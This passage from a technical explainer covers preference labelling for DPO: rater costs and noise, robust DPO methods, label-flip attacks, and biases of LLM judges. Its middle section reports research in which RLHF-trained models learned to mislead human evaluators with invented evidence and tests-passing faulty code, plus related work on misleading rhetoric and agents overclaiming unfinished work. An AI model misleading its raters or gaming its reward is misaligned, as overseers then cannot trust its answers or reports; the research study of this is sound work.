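A rater comparing long answers therefore costs about six times as much as the expensive judge and over 800 times as much as the cheap one. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and model labels on the same task, though that task was classifying short TikTok comments. A human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent.

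Most of these figures leave out the cost of management and wasted work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some of the workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33.

Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000. It might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Weekly batches let the developer send raters answers from a newer version of the model each week. But data companies schedule their raters weeks ahead, so if training falls behind, the raters may spend their hours comparing answers from a model the developer no longer wants to improve.

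### From agreement to accuracy

Developers seldom know the right label for a pair, so they measure how often raters agree. The InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3%. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

Turning agreement into accuracy takes two assumptions: one answer in each pair is truly better, and raters make their errors independently. If each rater is right with probability p, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

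agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% then means each rater is right 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. A majority of three raters is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which happens 93% of the time (0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16).

Both assumptions can fail without changing the agreement rate. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of pairs, and the other 54% are matters of taste on which people split evenly. Raters still agree 73% of the time, but on the disputed pairs a majority vote reflects only the taste of the three people who happened to rate them.

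Or suppose raters are right 84% of the time on 90% of pairs, but on the other 10% a confident wrong answer fools 84% of them. Agreement is again 73%, but each rater is now right only 77% of the time, and a majority of three is right 85% of the time. On the misleading pairs, voting raises the error rate from 84% to 93%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) found that single raters agreed with the researchers about summaries 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. The second figure should be 78% if the researchers were as accurate as the raters and all errors were independent, or 72% if all the disagreement came from even splits in taste. Independent error therefore fits the disagreement over these summaries well, although mistakes that raters and researchers share wouldn't show up in this comparison.

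Pairs from a single policy are harder to label. In the same study, agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, and was lowest when the least proficient raters compared two high-temperature samples from one policy. By the formula above, 65% agreement implies 77% accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that similar answers from one policy often have no clear right label, which also makes it hard to audit the raters. Sampling both answers from the policy gives training pairs that suit the model better, but the labels are noisier.

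### Separating error from taste

Showing a rater the same pair twice helps separate error from taste. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, though with so few comparisons this figure could easily be off by ten points. Raters with firm tastes would repeat their own choices even when they disagreed with one another, so a good part of the disagreement on such pairs probably comes from raters being inconsistent. Choices first marked "slightly better" were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better".

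Extra ratings reduce error, but when raters differ in taste, a majority vote hides the minority's preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers. If one person rates each pair, about 60% of the labels will favour the concise answer, which reflects the mild preference people have. If a large panel rates each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, nearly every label will favour the concise answer, and DPO will train the model towards a much stronger preference than people have.

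### Careless raters and raters who use AI

Suppose raters would choose the better answer 84% of the time, but 20% of the labels are random. Then about 77% of the labels correctly mark the better answer (0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.5). If someone reverses those 20% instead, about 70% are correct (0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16).

| Labels | Better answer chosen | Agreement between two raters | Majority of three correct | Bradley-Terry score gap |
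|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 84% | 73% | 93% | 1.66 |
| 20% random | 77% | 65% | 87% | 1.22 |
| 20% reversed | 70% | 58% | 79% | 0.87 |

Random labels weaken the preference in the data but don't reverse it, and more ratings can make up for them. When 20% of labels are random, a majority of five raters is right 92% of the time, about as often as a majority of three careful raters.

Audits fairly easily catch raters who choose at random. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20 pairs with known answers, someone who guesses passes 2% of the time. The audit pairs should be clear enough that a careful rater is right on about 95% of them and almost always passes. If they were as hard as ordinary pairs, about 9% of careful raters would fail.

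An audit of this kind won't catch a rater who pastes each pair into a chatbot, because a good model also labels the clear pairs correctly. The developer then pays human rates for a model's labels and inherits that model's biases without knowing which model it was. For the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one described seeing it "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

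Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. A Mercor spokesperson told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have broken the rule. Reviewers who check other contractors' work look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. These signs are useful for written critiques, but when a rater only clicks A or B, reviewers have little besides speed to judge by.

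A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately chose the worst answer. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. If there were that many raters, the effect would be small. Even among only a hundred raters with equal workloads, one who always chose the worst answer would lower the 84% only to 83.3%. Accounts from four anonymous people can't show how common either practice is.

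### How DPO responds to wrong labels

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) measured the damage from wrong labels by reversing some of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs and had a reward model compare its answers with those of the same model after DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good.

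| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Half of all random labels are right by chance, so labelling 20% of pairs at random has the same effect as reversing 10% of the labels. In this experiment, that would lower DPO's performance by about four points.

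Conservative and robust DPO both need an estimate of ε, the share of reversed labels, and Luo and colleagues gave them the true figure. Conservative DPO treats every label as slightly uncertain, which made the results worse. Robust DPO corrects the loss so that errors cancel out on average, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

robust loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss(as labelled) − ε × loss(labels swapped) ] / (1 − 2ε)

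For a pair with a margin of 0.5, the ordinary DPO loss is 0.474 with the right label and 0.974 with the wrong one. If one label in ten is wrong (ε = 0.1), the robust losses are 0.412 and 1.037. Their weighted average is 0.9 × 0.412 + 0.1 × 1.037 = 0.474, the same as the ordinary loss with the right label. The correction works only on average and can't identify which labels are wrong.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO try to identify mislabelled pairs. RW-DPO, proposed by Luo and colleagues, first trains the policy with ordinary DPO and then finds pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. It gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A pair counts in full at 1, has no effect at ½, and counts as reversed at 0. The method then trains the policy again with the new weights and repeats the process.

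Both methods did better than DPO even on the original labels, with none reversed. UltraFeedback's own errors might explain this. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of a sample of the original labels. But finding wrong labels doesn't seem to be the main reason for the improvement. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed pairs, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were reversed. Luo and colleagues calculated that PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels, yet it did just as well. *PLC-DPO* reports better detection, with the method estimating an average 47% chance of error for reversed pairs and 20% for the rest.

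Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on any such method. If a label is equally likely to be right or reversed before the test, even the best test based on that one label is wrong as often as a careful rater would prefer the worse answer under the Bradley-Terry model. This happens 5% of the time for a score gap of 3 and 16% of the time for the gap of 1.66 in the example above. A second label may therefore be more useful for close pairs, which are common when both answers come from one policy.

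These experiments reversed labels at random, and random errors are easier for the correction methods to handle than real mistakes would be. If raters share a bias, the policy learns it too, and a method that gives less weight to labels that conflict with the policy may then discount the few raters who didn't share the bias.

Deliberate sabotage needs a different defence, because a saboteur could mislabel the pairs that would do the most harm. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes dropping the pairs whose reversal would affect training most. Reversing a label changes the direction of its effect but not the size, so a developer can identify these pairs without knowing which labels are false. But the method also drops influential pairs with correct labels, so a gentler version gives influential pairs less weight instead.

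### Preferences that raters share

A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-labelled data has low noise and high bias. Human labels still have some biases, and DPO amplifies them. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, then by Pan and colleagues' formula, DPO with β at 0.1 makes the odds of the longer answer about 7 times as high. Collecting more labels from the same raters does not correct this bias and only makes the model more certain to learn it.

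*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers more readily when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. Lambert adds that the opening of an answer can influence the choice too much, and that raters favour certain formatting. A developer can count words and bullet points and rebalance the pairs. Flattery is harder to remove because it is harder to count, and raters may not notice that it affects them. Lambert mentions an idea from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the person who writes a prompt perhaps shouldn't also choose between the answers, since people like to hear their own views confirmed. That would make long conversations hard to collect, because the writer would have to wait for someone else's choice before continuing.

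Higher ratings can accompany worse answers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also made empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements much more common.

### Do raters approve more wrong answers after training?

Wen and colleagues tested whether training teaches a model to persuade people instead of being right. They used reinforcement learning to train two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the question task, the reward came from a reward model trained either on human judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For the programming task, the reward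 depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests.

The researchers then had 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judge the arguments. They had three minutes and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
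|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

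A later attempt to replicate part of the study failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

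When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both models and switched to the newer Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With Llama 3.1 and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that popular training software often cuts off long inputs and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. The second point is fair, but a rater who can skim a passage still has far more information about it than a reward model whose input leaves it out.

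The effect size that Wen and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. The risk remains plausible where the policy can't find the right answer and the rater can't check it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval rewards the policy for misleading people. A developer can reduce the risk by giving raters the source documents and enough time to use them, and by dropping prompts that the policy lacks the information to answer.

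### Experts, AI help and users as raters

Better-qualified raters help most when a question has an answer they can check. The cost figures in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* imply that carefully recruited students got about 81% of examples right and crowdworkers about 69%. The advantage is less clear on matters of judgment. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on summaries only 73% of the time, about as often as the raters did. Dropping the raters with the lowest agreement brought no improvement.

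AI critiques could help raters find errors they would otherwise miss, but there is little evidence on how well this works when the mistakes are persuasive. Wen and colleagues list four kinds of help: critiques, generated test cases, debates between models, and splitting a task into smaller parts. They name one earlier study of critiques that tested its method on subtle, misleading errors and note that most of the others did not. Some developers allow such help anyway. The guideline for human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) covers the use of language models and web search, which Mercor's contracts would forbid. A critique can also pass on the critic's biases, so it is worth having some raters label the same pairs without critiques.

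People can also mark the parts of each answer they like and dislike, and a language model then rewrites the disliked parts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, this took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than simply choosing the better one, and produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. However, the rewritten passages don't come from the model being trained, so the pairs are only partly on-policy.

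Users may be the best judges of answers to their own questions, and they cost nothing, but nobody can screen them or give them audit questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, prefers it with probability

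1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50. Someone clicking at random would choose it about 25 times, and would reach 37 in less than one in a thousand sets of 50. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts, and the developer drops the labels of the least attentive.

Cai and Li tested the effect of dropping inattentive users in a simulation of 400 users who labelled 50 pairs each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices. In four settings, dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised a DPO-trained model's win rate against its starting point by 1 to 6 points, for example from 63% to 67%. Real users may be less consistent, since they could be careful with short answers and careless with long ones.

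The method fails when both answers come from the same model, because μ is then 0.5 and attentive and careless users choose each side equally often. In Cai and Li's test of this case, the filter left the win rate at 59%, although removing the users who were truly inattentive would have raised it to 67%. A developer who wants on-policy pairs could compare the current policy with an earlier version, provided the two differ enough in quality that attentive users choose differently from careless ones.

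## Labelling pairs with a stronger model

A language model can compare two answers for a fraction of a cent, so many developers use a stronger model as the judge instead of paying people. This also lets them label each new batch of the policy's answers on the day they sample it. But judge models have systematic biases, such as favoring long or heavily formatted answers, and the policy picks these up in training.

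### From criteria to a label

The procedure for comparing two answers has five steps:

1. Write the criteria. Define "better" and specify which quality comes first when two conflict, such as accuracy over helpfulness.
2. Choose between asking the judge to compare the two answers and asking it to score each one separately.
3. For comparisons, ask twice, with each answer first once. Record the probability that the judge assigns to each answer, or run it several times and count.
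4. Average the results from the two orders.
5. Discard pairs with an average close to 0.5, and label the rest.

Suppose a judge favours answer A with probability 0.70 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. A developer who tried only one order would mark A as chosen in the first case and B in the second. Averaging the two orders gives 0.575, a slight preference for A. Converted to log-odds, the scale used for score gaps in the Bradley-Terry model, the two probabilities are 0.85 and −0.20. Half their sum, 0.32, is the preference for A. Half their difference, 0.52, is the preference for whichever answer comes first, so this judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 63% of the time.

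A developer who discards averages between 0.4 and 0.6 would drop this pair. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a simpler rule and counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. That rule suits judges that return only a letter, but it discards more pairs. If a judge favoured A with probability 0.95 when A came first and 0.48 when A came second, the average would be 0.715. The averaging rule would keep that pair, while the simpler rule would usually drop it.

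Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem of order and needs fewer calls. Comparing all pairs of eight answers in both orders takes 56 calls, while scoring them takes eight. But coarse scores produce many ties. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on pairs with known labels. On a five-point scale, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the better answer a higher score in only 50% of pairs, and Mistral 7B did so in 17%. Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so most of Mistral's failures must have been ties.

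Garg and colleagues got much better results by asking a model whether an answer was acceptable and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. One model gave a correct Fibonacci program 0.67 and a version with a wrong special case 0.35. Qwen and Mistral both reached 78% accuracy with this method. The wording mattered, since Qwen's accuracy fell to 58% with prompts meant for other kinds of task.

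Direct comparisons have the opposite fault, because they can produce a winner when the two answers hardly differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 pairs of good answers that averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when two small OpenAI models scored each answer separately. The same models still picked winners when they compared the answers, and on some pairs the winner changed from run to run.

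### Order, length and formatting

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, measured the preferences of 15 judges on answers of known quality. They built the answers from true and false statements and added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to about half. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The table shows their estimates for seven of the judges, converted to probabilities. The last column gives the share of the five best answers, out of 30, that placed in the top five when ranked by the judge's verdicts.

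| Judge | Picks the first of two equal answers | Picks the elaborated one of two equal answers | Best answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 86% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 8% | 73% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 38% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 51% | 100% |

The figures for elaboration depend on a statistical assumption, so they are best used to compare judges. Those for Opus 4.8 also come from a single set of answers. Even so, the stronger judges clearly favoured elaboration less, though several still strongly favoured the first answer.

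The direction of position bias can change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost neutral in Xu and colleagues' test, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries in both orders, it chose whichever was shown second both times for 794 pairs and whichever was shown first both times for only one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini to compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays. When its verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for school texts and 3% of the time for essays. A correction measured on one task could therefore make verdicts on another worse, while judging each pair in both orders works for either task.

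The order of the responses can also decide most verdicts. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), *Who Judges Matters*, four families of open models changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order changed. Random errors can't explain a rate above 50%, because if a judge picks A with probability p regardless of order, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Averaging the verdicts from both orders cancels position effects, but it turns the reversed pairs into ties and loses any real preference the judge had. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), verdicts were inconsistent for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% with Llama 3 8B, so a better judge can preserve a lot of data.

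Length bias is mostly a preference for answers that seem more substantial. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always chose an elaborated answer over a plain one with the same content, but marked down obvious filler. Judges also differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured length preference on a scale where positive values favour longer answers and negative values favour shorter ones. Llama and two Gemini models scored between 0.24 and 0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12.

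Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Style bias, mostly a preference for markdown over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was at most 0.04. Xu and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini judge chose the markdown version in every pair that differed only in format. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University reversed GPT-4o's choice 39% of the time by rewriting answers as comprehensive lists and 37% of the time by changing their length.

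A developer can address some of this bias in the prompt. Guo and colleagues, for example, asked their judge to prefer short answers. One of Soumik's debiasing methods raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 points. But such instructions need testing, because a judge told to ignore length may also mark down answers that are long for a good reason.

### Text from related models

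Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family. A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared the support each family's answers received from a judge of the same family with the support they received from other judges. Support from same-family judges was higher for all four families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adding human labels as a measure of quality didn't reduce the effect.

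The judges may have favoured text from their own model family partly because it was more familiar. They assigned about twice as much probability per token to that text as to other text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

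A stronger judge may not favour its own responses any less. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Disguising which model wrote a response helps only partly. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced the bias by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed more of the differences in style.

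On-policy pairs largely avoid this problem. Both answers come from the policy, so a judge's preference for that model's text favours neither, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* notes about pairs from a single model. The judge may still favour the answer it finds more predictable. The bias matters more when a developer mixes the policy's answers with those of other models, as Liquid AI did for LFM2, particularly if the judge is from the same family as one of the models.

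### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, in both orders, and then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21% of prompts. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the judge is more reliable for ranking two models than for labelling individual pairs.

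Yorke's judge scored each comparison from −2 to 2 with the responses in both orders, and the average of the two scores was the margin. Outcomes with small margins changed most often.

| Size of margin | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

These figures are the best argument for discarding near-ties, although roughly half of Yorke's prompts had a margin of 0 or 0.5.

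The judge's instructions also affect its labels. When Yorke put accuracy first in the criteria, 27% of outcomes differed from the original setup, about 7 points more than reruns alone would explain, though the overall score barely moved. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning made the judge much more repeatable, with only 6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. But that setup also dropped other instructions, and ties rose from 19% to 44%, so the judge may have been more repeatable just because it made fewer distinctions.

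Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, because the computers that serve the model can introduce small numerical differences. Ayyagari found in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) that verdicts on individual items varied even with a fixed model version at temperature zero. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three current models scored law essays three times each at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave nearly the same scores every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied somewhat.

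Model judges are more consistent on clear-cut questions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether agents that had left work unfinished admitted it, failed to mention it or claimed to have finished. A single verdict matched the majority of eight 97.7% of the time. On Yagubyan's closely matched answers, about 14% of verdicts went against the majority, and a developer would need 11 votes to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. As with human raters, extra votes don't correct a bias that the votes share.

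### Why close pairs suffer most

Two answers from the same policy are often similar in quality, so a small bias can decide which one the judge prefers. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the longer answer's Bradley-Terry score. If the better answer is shorter, the judge still chooses it 88% of the time when its true advantage is 3, but only 38% of the time when its advantage is 0.5.

Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, so the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. The judge chooses the longer answer in 55% of pairs when the advantage is 3 and in 72% when it is 0.5. The policy then learns to write longer answers.

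Position effects are also larger for close pairs. For the quarter of school texts closest in difficulty, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 66% of the time, against 96% for the quarter furthest apart. Brocai and Becker argue that such inconsistency does little harm when ranking texts, because a close pair carries little information about the overall order. In training, too, choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers does little harm if the errors are random, but a consistent preference for length or lists adds up over 100,000 pairs.

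### Agreement with people and how to audit a judge

Soumik compared five judges with reference labels on three benchmarks. The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash with combined debiasing methods, agreed with the labels 71.0% of the time. Reference labels can contain errors too, so the judge's error rate isn't necessarily 29%. If their errors were independent, a judge that is right on 81% of pairs and a human rater who is right on 84% would agree on only 71%.

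How often people agree with each other roughly limits how often a judge can agree with them. Awuni and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label, including ties, to 66.5% of items. On those items, the panel of open models matched the annotators 57% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have matched them 42% of the time.

Models label pairs more accurately when the quality difference is objective. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with true and false statements, GPT-5.1 and the two larger Claude models in the table identified every best answer. However, high accuracy on easy pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on close ones. On LLMBar, a benchmark with human-checked labels, GPT-4o-mini was right on 94% of ordinary pairs but only 58% of pairs in which the worse answer was superficially attractive.

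A developer can audit a judge on the pairs it will actually label:

1. Draw about 300 pairs at random from the policy's answers, and have two people label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict.
2. Compare the judge's agreement with one person to the two people's agreement with each other.
3. Separate the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer from those in which they preferred the shorter one. Do the same for formatting.
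4. Rewrite some answers with the same content but a different length or layout, and count how often the verdict changes.
5. Repeat the whole run without changes to measure instability.

With 300 pairs and 70% agreement, the margin of error is about 5 points; with 100 pairs, it is about 9. The third step can reveal a problem that the overall figure doesn't show. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 200 pairs and the judge agreed on 180 of them (90%), while people preferred the shorter answer in the other 100 and the judge agreed on 45 (45%). Overall agreement is 75%, slightly above the 73% typical of human raters, even though the judge disagreed with people on most of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer.

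The sample should include unsafe and factually wrong answers, since Google warns in its guidance that LLM judges can miss them, as Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

A judge's verdicts alone can't show whether it prefers long answers for their length or their quality, so measuring length bias requires human labels or controlled rewrites. Xu and colleagues proved that raising the assumed quality of every long answer and lowering the assumed length bias by the same amount leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help determine which explanation was right, but rewriting the same content at two lengths did, because any difference in preference must then come from the length.

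Correcting for length without such evidence can make judgements worse. On the deceptive LLMBar pairs, a correction for length and format, fitted to human labels, raised accuracy from 58% to 86%. But on a set of summaries where people did prefer longer ones, Xu and colleagues' correction lowered the share of the best summaries that were found from 52% to 43%. They suggest making a correction only if it agrees with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected judge does. In their tests with 10 or more labels, no harmful correction met this standard, but even with 40 labels only 59% of the useful ones did.

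### A prompted judge or a trained reward model

A reward model scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias and few ties. It can run on the developer's own hardware, which makes it the practical choice for scoring 64 or 200 samples per prompt. Prompted judges cost more, and their prices vary widely. Soumik's best configuration cost about $100 per 100,000 judgments, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the same debiasing methods cost about 15 times as much and agreed slightly less often with the labels.

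Trained models also tend to be more consistent than prompted ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model trained to estimate whether an answer meets a criterion, which took about a fifth of a second per request. Over five runs on one set of answers, only 2.9% of its verdicts changed, all of them close to the threshold. Luna, a prompted language model, gave the same verdict twice on 87% of 82 items from other sets. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. According to the paper's title, the two kinds of judge were also "wrong in the same places", so consistency didn't make the decision models more accurate on hard cases.

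A prompted judge is much easier to change than a reward model. If a developer decides that answers should admit uncertainty more often, adding one sentence to the prompt may be enough, whereas a reward model would need new labels and retraining. The developer still needs to audit the new prompt, as Yorke's results show.

Reward models can also do poorly on answers unlike those in their training data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested two reward models on 500 pairs of answers written by a Zephyr model. The one trained on about 60,000 preference pairs agreed with GPT-4o only 62% of the time, and the one trained on 555,000 agreed only 66% of the time.

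A prompted judge is therefore the better choice while the criteria are still changing. Once they are settled, the developer can train a reward model on the judge's labels to score large numbers of samples. The reward model will also learn the judge's biases, so the audit should come before training. The reward model may need retraining as the policy changes.

### Why not copy the stronger model's answers?

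A model good enough to judge the policy's answers can usually write better ones. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers would do better to train the policy on those answers with SFT than to have the stronger model label pairs. In common recipes of the time, GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs, so a model could improve during preference training simply because GPT-4 was a better teacher than GPT-3.5.

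To test this, they used the same prompts in three ways. They trained one model on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts and another on GPT-4's. They trained the third on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the rest. DPO with GPT-4's labels usually beat imitation of GPT-3.5, often by more than 10 points on AlpacaEval. But imitation of GPT-4 matched or beat DPO for every model they tried. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers to the 10% of prompts used before DPO, training on its labels added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

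Sharma and colleagues illustrate one reason with an artificial problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Even with perfect labels on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, the student stays below the teacher, because it rarely samples an answer as good as the teacher's. The toy policy whose best answer turns up in only 2% of pairs has the same problem. Imitating the teacher moves the student to the teacher's level directly.

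The experiment is a limited test of on-policy pairs. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model, because Sharma and colleagues found that this worked better than two answers from the SFT model. The teacher probably wrote the better answer in most pairs, which would bring DPO close to SFT, as in Pan and colleagues' proof. Sharma and colleagues also labelled the pairs only once, so the student could not improve in stages.

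GPT-4 was the teacher, the labeller and the judge of the final answers, so it may have overrated students that imitated its writing. In *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026), judges favoured student models trained on data written by a model related to the judge. The students trained with DPO had also learned from GPT-4's preferences, so the net effect is unclear.

Ai2 later found that DPO improved Olmo 3 after imitation had stopped helping. The two findings are consistent if imitation helps until the student has learned most of what it can copy, and comparisons help after that. A developer with access to a much stronger model should therefore start with SFT on its answers, then check whether labelled pairs of the policy's own answers add anything. Labels aren't necessarily cheaper, since the judge's reading of two long answers can cost more than writing one.

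### When no stronger model exists

The developer of the strongest model has no better model to imitate or to use as a judge, but can let the model judge its own answers. Garg and colleagues describe the best-known version, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), in which a model writes several answers, scores each out of 5 when given a judging prompt, and trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. They object that the training targets the model's answers but not its judging. Small models also give many ties on such a scale, so Garg and colleagues score answers by the probability of "Yes" instead. They report that models trained on their own labels of this kind did about as well as models trained on labels from a leading reward model.

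In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) teach a model to judge answers during SFT. Their method, SELF-JUDGE, includes examples of choosing the better of two answers as another kind of instruction in the SFT data. The resulting model then compares fresh answers from the policy, which starts as a copy of this model. SELF-JUDGE did better than the alternatives they tested and needed no separate reward model.

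Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, scores each answer by the reward implicit in DPO, which is β times the answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model. It doesn't prompt the model to judge the answers.

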